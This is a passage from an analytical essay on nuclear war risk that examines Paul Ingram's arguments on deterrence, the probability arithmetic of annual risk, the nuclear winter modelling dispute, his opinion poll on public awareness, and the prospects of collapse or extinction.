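Age is a more immediate problem for the patrols. The UK Defence Journal's *The crisis behind Britain's record-breaking submarine patrols* describes a submarine that returned after about 205 days at sea. Repairs to the old fleet take longer than they used to, so the submarines that still work have to stay at sea longer. The first replacement is due to enter service early next decade, according to the Royal Navy's *£8.4bn injection into Dreadnoughts to carry nuclear deterrent programme into 2030s* (2026). Ingram wondered whether Britain had ordered its new nuclear-capable jets partly as insurance against a break in the patrols. He pointed out that the jets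 would be a poor substitute because the United States controls the bombs they would carry.

### What a small yearly chance adds up to

If the chance of nuclear war is p every year, and what happens in one year has no effect on the next, then the chance of avoiding nuclear war is 1 − p for one year and (1 − p)^n for n years. The chance of at least one nuclear war in n years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

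| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of at least one in a century | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 92% |
| 1% | 63% | 44% |
| 3.6% | 97% | 5% |

The last column covers the 81 years since August 1945. If the annual chance of nuclear war were 1%, the chance of avoiding one for that long would be nearly half, so our survival is weak evidence about whether the risk is that high. Survival is only about twice as likely with an annual chance of 0.1% as with one of 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, we can rule out only annual chances above about 3.6%.

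These figures are illustrations, not Ingram's estimates. Martin Hellman, who studies nuclear risk using engineering methods, put the risk at about 1% a year. Scouras, who edited the book containing Hellman's chapter, warned in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that such estimates differ widely and are all of questionable validity because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis.

The assumption that the chance of war is the same every year is also doubtful. Bunn recalls that John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three. If he was even roughly right, that crisis carried more risk than decades at 0.1% a year. If a century had 98 calm years, each with a 0.05% chance of war, and two crisis years, each with a 20% chance, the chance of at least one war would be about 39%, compared with about 5% without the crises. On these numbers, governments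 would reduce the risk far more by avoiding crises than by making calm years slightly safer, and Bunn calls preventing crises the key step.

The years are not independent of one another either. A frightening crisis may make leaders more cautious for a decade, or it may start an arms race that makes the next crisis worse. The formula also treats a single detonation and an all-out exchange as the same event, though their consequences would be very different.

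In August 2025 Ingram said that the risk was far above a tolerable level. Whether he is right depends on how bad a nuclear war would be as well as how likely it is. On the 2023 panel, Patricia Lewis, a physicist who was then research director for international security at the London think tank Chatham House, said that the probability of nuclear use was very hard to calculate, but that even a low probability would mean a high risk because the consequences are so severe.

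In an online comment, Ingram endorsed another writer's view that people who calculate nuclear risk must also try to imagine it. Imagination can help people grasp what a nuclear war would do, but it is a poor guide to how likely one is. Weiner lists judging by whatever comes easily to mind as a common error in human reasoning, and critics of deterrence can make it as easily as generals can.

### Should governments discount Russian threats?

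Ingram told the 2023 audience he was worried that Western capitals were taking Russian nuclear threats less seriously than they had a year earlier. Someone asked whether the change was rational, since Russia hadn't acted on its threats. Ingram answered that the danger would grow as Russia's position got worse.

This is a good but limited answer. If Putin would use nuclear weapons only when facing defeat, the fact that he hasn't used them before that point is weak evidence of what he would do once he reached it. But unless Ingram can say roughly where that point lies, no amount of contrary evidence could count against his claim that the threat is real, whereas the American estimate about Crimea at least included a condition.

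Lewis worried about the opposite mistake, making too much of Putin's threats, because it could feed the belief that nuclear weapons are useful for coercion. If leaders gain from making nuclear threats, she argued, other would-be despots will want the weapons too. Gower agreed.

Ingram's advice was mostly about what governments believe, and Lewis's was about what they say. A government can follow both by planning carefully for Russian nuclear use while saying little about it in public. It can't follow both when it has to decide whether to support a Ukrainian advance that Putin might regard as intolerable. Holding back would reward his threat, while going ahead would risk him carrying it out. Ingram acknowledged that there were no easy answers.

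Attacks on states without nuclear weapons may also encourage proliferation. Bunn thinks the recent wars against Iran have probably given it a stronger incentive to get the bomb, and guesses that it is now more likely to have nuclear weapons in ten years.

### The risks of giving deterrence up

Defenders of deterrence can accept that it might fail catastrophically and still argue that removing it would make major wars more likely. Weiner notes that the US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review credited deterrence with a significant decline in deaths from war.

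Deterrence could save many lives by preventing large wars. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), a statistical study, estimated a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. If deterrence prevented every war of that size, and each would have killed about 60 million people, it would save at least 26 million lives per century on average. This assumption is generous to deterrence, because the study found no clear sign that the rate of large wars has changed since 1945.

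Now suppose that the annual chance of nuclear war is 0.1%, that one nuclear war in ten becomes all-out, and that an all-out war kills five billion people, a figure from modelling that Ingram has cited. The average toll would be nearly 50 million deaths per century, and deterrence would do more harm than good. At an annual chance of about 0.05%, the harm and the good would roughly balance. Nobody knows the true chance well enough to say whether it is above or below that level. But critics who think a nuclear war could kill billions can conclude that deterrence does more harm than good without believing that such a war is likely.

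This comparison makes disarmament look safer than it is, though, because it assumes that a world without nuclear weapons would have no nuclear wars. The United States had no nuclear weapons when the Second World War began, and it used two before the war ended. States fighting a future world war might rebuild their arsenals, as Schelling feared. These arsenals would probably be small at first, so a nuclear war might be closer to Hiroshima than to an all-out exchange.

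The objection is strongest against sudden or one-sided disarmament, which Ingram's Stepping Stones Approach doesn't propose. A sole-purpose declaration, for example, would leave the threat of retaliation in place. It could still do harm if, as some officials fear, it emboldened a rival to start a conventional war. Governments would have to weigh that danger against the benefit of promising to use nuclear weapons first in fewer situations.

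## Could nuclear war end civilisation?

In the modelling behind the figure of five billion deaths, the explosions kill fewer than a tenth as many people as the famine that follows. Many of those who starve live in countries that take no part in the war.

### From firestorm to famine

The heat of a nuclear explosion over a city starts fires, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If enough fuel burns over a wide area, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can stay for years. Sunlight warms the dark particles there, so they rise even higher. Enough soot would block sunlight and cause a nuclear winter, in which the ground cools, rainfall decreases and harvests fail around the world.

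In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023), a report on an opinion poll from that year, Ingram pointed to smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 that rose as high as 23 kilometres and stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months. He thought this was strong evidence that nuclear explosions would send a lot of soot to such heights. The smoke does show that sunlight can lift soot that is already high up. But the largest recent wildfires put only about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the smallest war in the table below would put up 250 times as much. Wildfires also can't show how much soot a burning city would produce.

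Ingram relies on famine estimates published in 2022 by a team led from Rutgers University. The researchers modelled how six war scenarios would affect the climate, crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people would have no food at the end of the second year.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons and explosive power of each | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
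| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last row shows a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with attacks on China too, and the other rows show wars between India and Pakistan. In the smallest war, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C and crops yield about 7% fewer calories. In the largest, farmland cools by nearly 15°C and crops yield about 90% fewer calories.

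The researchers assumed that countries would stop trading food, that stored food would run out in the first year, and that people would eat half of the grain now fed to animals. They also assumed that each country would give as many people as possible just enough food to survive and everyone else nothing, which minimises deaths without trade. They did not account for some measures that could save lives, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight, or for shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse.

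The results depend heavily on the assumption about trade. The researchers estimate that ending the food trade in 2010, without a war, would have left about 5% of people, roughly 350 million, without food. That is more than in the smallest war, where people eat some of the grain fed to animals. In the war with 500 weapons, 2.5 billion people go without food, yet there would be enough for everyone if countries shared it equally, households wasted none and people ate all the grain now fed to animals. Only the largest war would leave too little food for everyone however people shared it.

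Ingram goes a little further than the researchers. He wrote that a full-scale war could starve five billion people and threaten the survival of "the other three billion". He seems to have subtracted five billion from today's population, but the researchers used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, and they didn't conclude that the survivors would die. Still, he has reason to worry about the survivors, because harvests in the largest war are worst in the third and fourth years, after the period covered by the death count.

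### Would the soot get high enough?

The Rutgers team took their soot estimates from earlier work and assumed that the soot would reach the stratosphere, rather than modelling the fires themselves. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, modelled the smallest war in the table from the fireballs onwards in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot. Nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

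When they placed five million tonnes of soot higher in the atmosphere, they got much the same cooling as earlier researchers. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about what high-altitude soot would do to the climate. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traced their disagreement to the kind of fires that would burn and how much soot they would make.

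Alan Robock, a Rutgers climate scientist, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had burned too little fuel, assumed too much wind and ended the simulation too early. They also said the team had ignored the heat released when moisture condenses into cloud, which would carry smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos researchers tested a range of fuel loads and defended their wind speeds and timing. They agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research and that their simulated fires had not become a firestorm. But they argued that a firestorm was unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

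Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, modelled the same war and got a result between the two. According to ZME Science, they estimated that the world would cool by 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned, and hardly at all if only suburbs burned.

In 2021 the US Congress ordered a review of the whole subject, but it settled less than Ingram had hoped. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) includes no modelling of its own and does not estimate what any particular war would do. It finds the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people would respond afterwards, and recommends that research teams run the same scenarios and compare results. It also considers it more likely that a state would use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads,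 less than half the number in the Rutgers team's.

A smaller war with less soot could still be terrible. If 2,000 warheads hit cities and produced as much soot per warhead as the 4,400 in the table, the total would be about 68 million tonnes. If a quarter of that reached the stratosphere, it would be 17 million tonnes, slightly more than in the scenario that leaves 926 million people without food. But if nearly all of it stayed lower, as in the Los Alamos simulations, the cold would cause little famine. Warheads aimed at missile silos would produce much less soot than those aimed at cities.

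Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly expected severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps open the option of striking first, an option that looks much less attractive if the attacker would starve too. He may be right about their interests, but we can't infer from them how high the soot would rise.

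Measurements would help more, but the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, who worked on the Rutgers estimates, says nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings. He adds that no US agency has set up the research programme the National Academies called for. Both statements appear in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture at Stanford University. A United Nations panel was still reviewing the evidence in November, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), and Ross expects its report in 2027.

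### What people know about nuclear winter

Ingram thinks politicians and the public know far too little about these risks. On 25 January 2023 he polled 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States through an online survey company. Only 3.2% of the British and 7.5% of the Americans said they understood nuclear winter well from recent media or culture. A slightly larger share remembered it from the 1980s.

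Half of the people in each country answered questions about nuclear winter and then spent a minute looking at two infographics based on the Rutgers estimates. The other half, the control group, skipped this part. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Ukraine fires 40 missiles into Russia, and Russia responds by detonating three Hiroshima-sized weapons in Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Both groups were then asked how strongly they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

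| Group | Support for a nuclear strike, shown infographics | Support, control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 0.15 |
| United States | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 0.08 |
| Both countries | 266 of 1,500 (17.7%) | 315 of 1,500 (21.0%) | 0.02 |
| US Democrats | 15.8% | 24.6% | about 0.002 |
| UK Conservatives | 22.3% | 33.3% | about 0.06 |

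The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the infographics made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Ingram described all his results as significant at the 95% level, but neither country's result meets this threshold alone. The combined result does, so the poll is some evidence of a small effect.

His report also swaps the British and American counts in one passage. The counts of 135 and 157 are the British ones, since they add up to the 292 British respondents who supported a strike. Support was 14% lower among informed people in Britain and 17% lower in the United States, not 13% and 16% as he wrote.

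The fall among Democrats is much larger and easily passes the test. It would still pass after a standard correction for about two dozen comparisons, so it is probably not a fluke that Ingram found by looking at many groups. But it accounts for the whole American effect. Among Americans who weren't Democrats, 65 of those who saw the infographics supported a strike, against 62 in the control group. The poll can't show why Democrats would respond when other Americans didn't. Ingram highlighted supporters of the two governing parties, but the Conservative result rests on fewer than 250 people and narrowly fails the test.

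The informed group had also just answered questions about how many people would starve in a nuclear war, so the infographics may not explain the whole effect. And people answering a survey a minute after a lesson may react differently from a government in a crisis. The clearest result, which doesn't depend on the infographics, is that about four in five people in each country did not support a nuclear strike, while 84% in Britain and 78% in the United States supported a push for total global sanctions.

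Ingram argued that ignorance of the consequences of nuclear war could make deterrence less stable. A defender of deterrence could reply that teaching people about nuclear winter makes the threat of retaliation less credible if it leaves them less willing to retaliate. Ingram might answer that an attacker who expects to starve because of its own attack needs less deterring. Ross notes that some scientists call this "self-assured destruction". It applies only to attacks large enough to cool the climate, and three bombs in rural Ukraine would not do that. Ingram acknowledged this, but he doubted that escalation could be controlled, so he thought any nuclear use carried a high risk of nuclear winter. His doubts are reasonable, but they don't show that the risk is high.

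### Collapse far from the war

For most of his career, Ingram avoided the question of what would follow a nuclear war. After joining CSER, he wrote in an online comment that he had "consciously steered clear" of scenarios for nuclear use, consequences and resilience. In *How would humans react to nuclear catastrophe?* (2024), he and Adam Thomson, a former British ambassador to NATO, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to how societies would hold together.

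Ingram and Thomson expect that a nuclear war would be fought in the northern hemisphere, where much of the world economy lies. At least 70% of global trade is in or with the North, about 60% of the world's servers are in the United States, and Europe, North America and China produce more than half of global output. A war could destroy ports, power stations and communications within days. Distant governments might lose their trading partners, banking systems and internet at once, with refugees arriving and harvests about to fail. Local communities that still had resources might keep them for themselves. Ingram and Thomson conclude that societies in the southern hemisphere "might also implode".

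Ritchie, Ingram's former co-author, makes a similar argument about smaller wars in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (October 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. According to the paper, modern systems for food, water, energy and finance are closely linked and built for efficiency rather than resilience. Even a "limited" exchange could therefore sharply raise food prices and cut off water and power well beyond the blast zones.

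These arguments make severe disruption very plausible, but it could fall short of collapse. A country that loses its foreign servers and export markets may become much poorer while its government survives and its farmers keep working. Ingram and Thomson note that trains were running into Hiroshima within three days of the bomb. They think residents would be slower to return today because people now understand radiation, and Japan in 1945 had lost two cities, not hundreds. Still, the example shows how quickly people can restore basic services when outside help can reach them. The National Academies committee likewise thought that global connections could help with recovery as well as spread harm.

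The Rutgers team already assumed that the food trade would stop, so we also can't simply add the deaths from a collapse of trade to their total. The extra danger comes from what they left out, such as failing governments and shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

Ingram and Thomson want a global study of how people would get water, food, shelter and health care after a nuclear war, followed by preparations such as seed banks and plans for keeping governments working. They think officials who had to plan for the aftermath would better understand the consequences if deterrence failed. But the same plans might persuade some officials that their country could survive a nuclear war, which would make them less cautious.

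### Catastrophe, collapse or extinction

A global catastrophe severely harms people across most of the world. Civilisation collapses if states, long-distance trade and advanced technology break down over wide areas. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. On this definition, a collapse is existential only if people never recover from it, though some authors count any collapse of civilisation as existential.

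Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that nuclear war belongs only in the first category. He accepts that it could kill billions and set civilisation back centuries, but sees "no credible scenario" in which nobody survives to repopulate the earth. He recounts earlier fears that did not hold up. In 1942 physicists on the American bomb project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but later calculated that this was virtually impossible. In the 1950s people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, and in the 1970s that the loss of the ozone layer would expose everyone to deadly ultraviolet light. Scouras suspects that some campaigners talk about extinction because they think it strengthens the case for disarmament.

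Recent work supports Ingram's point about ultraviolet light. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, estimated that the smallest war in the table would cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century. The largest would slightly reduce such deaths, because soot would block the sunlight at first. They did not estimate the damage to crops.

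Scouras's history is less reassuring about nuclear winter, because scientists' errors about fallout don't mean they are wrong about soot. He and two colleagues consider nuclear winter plausible, poorly understood and neglected by the American government, according to *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, a summary of their 2024 report.

Others don't rule out extinction. The political scientist Daniel Deudney (2024) writes that a large nuclear war "might render humanity extinct", but the works he cites in support date from 1979 to 1982, before the main research on nuclear winter. Toon says deaths could approach the population of the planet. He compares nuclear winter with the aftermath of the asteroid that wiped out about 75% of known species 66 million years ago, though he notes that the asteroid's effects were more extreme.

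The Rutgers estimates suggest that nuclear war would not cause human extinction. Even in the largest war modelled, about 1.4 billion people would still have food at the end of the second year, roughly as many as were alive in the late nineteenth century. Australia and New Zealand would fare better than most countries, though refugees might strain their supplies. Scouras is probably right that humanity would survive. He has less support for assuming that the survivors would rebuild, because nobody has seen a global industrial society collapse, let alone recover.

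Ingram's wording varies. In his CSER profile he spoke of existential threats and said that people had learned in the late 1940s that humanity could destroy "itself and life on earth". None of the research described here suggests that nuclear war would end all life. In his poll report he used the milder phrase "global catastrophic risks", and with Thomson he wrote that civilisation might continue as "a pale shadow". This more careful view is close to that of Scouras, who also expects survivors and a civilisation set back a long way. The difference between five billion deaths and extinction matters enormously to anyone who counts the lives of future generations, but much less to Ingram's case against deterrence, because five billion deaths would be enough to support it.

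### Dangers that make each other worse

Ingram doesn't think governments should treat nuclear war as a separate problem. In the CSER profile, he said people often see climate change, pandemics, wars and economic crises as competing for attention, "when the real challenge is how we manage their interaction". For example, a drought might worsen a dispute between two nuclear-armed neighbours, and a new technology might give their leaders less time to think. A nuclear war would leave the survivors much less able to cope with a pandemic.

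Ingram thinks that people instinctively respond to threats with fight or flight, that states behave in much the same way, and that survival now depends on cooperation. This is why he is so concerned about the damage he says deterrence does to trust.

The famine estimates illustrate his point better than anything he offers. After the 500-weapon war, everyone would eat if governments shared food, but 2.5 billion people would starve if they didn't. Governments would have to share when trust between them was at its lowest.

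Ingram's view is hard to test as a general theory, though. He doesn't say how strongly one danger affects another, or how much cooperation would improve if governments gave up nuclear threats. The dangers also do compete for attention in at least one sense, because money a government spends on one can't be spent on another. His approach is most useful for finding measures that help against several dangers at once. For example, a food reserve would save lives after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption like Tambora's in 1815, which caused famines.
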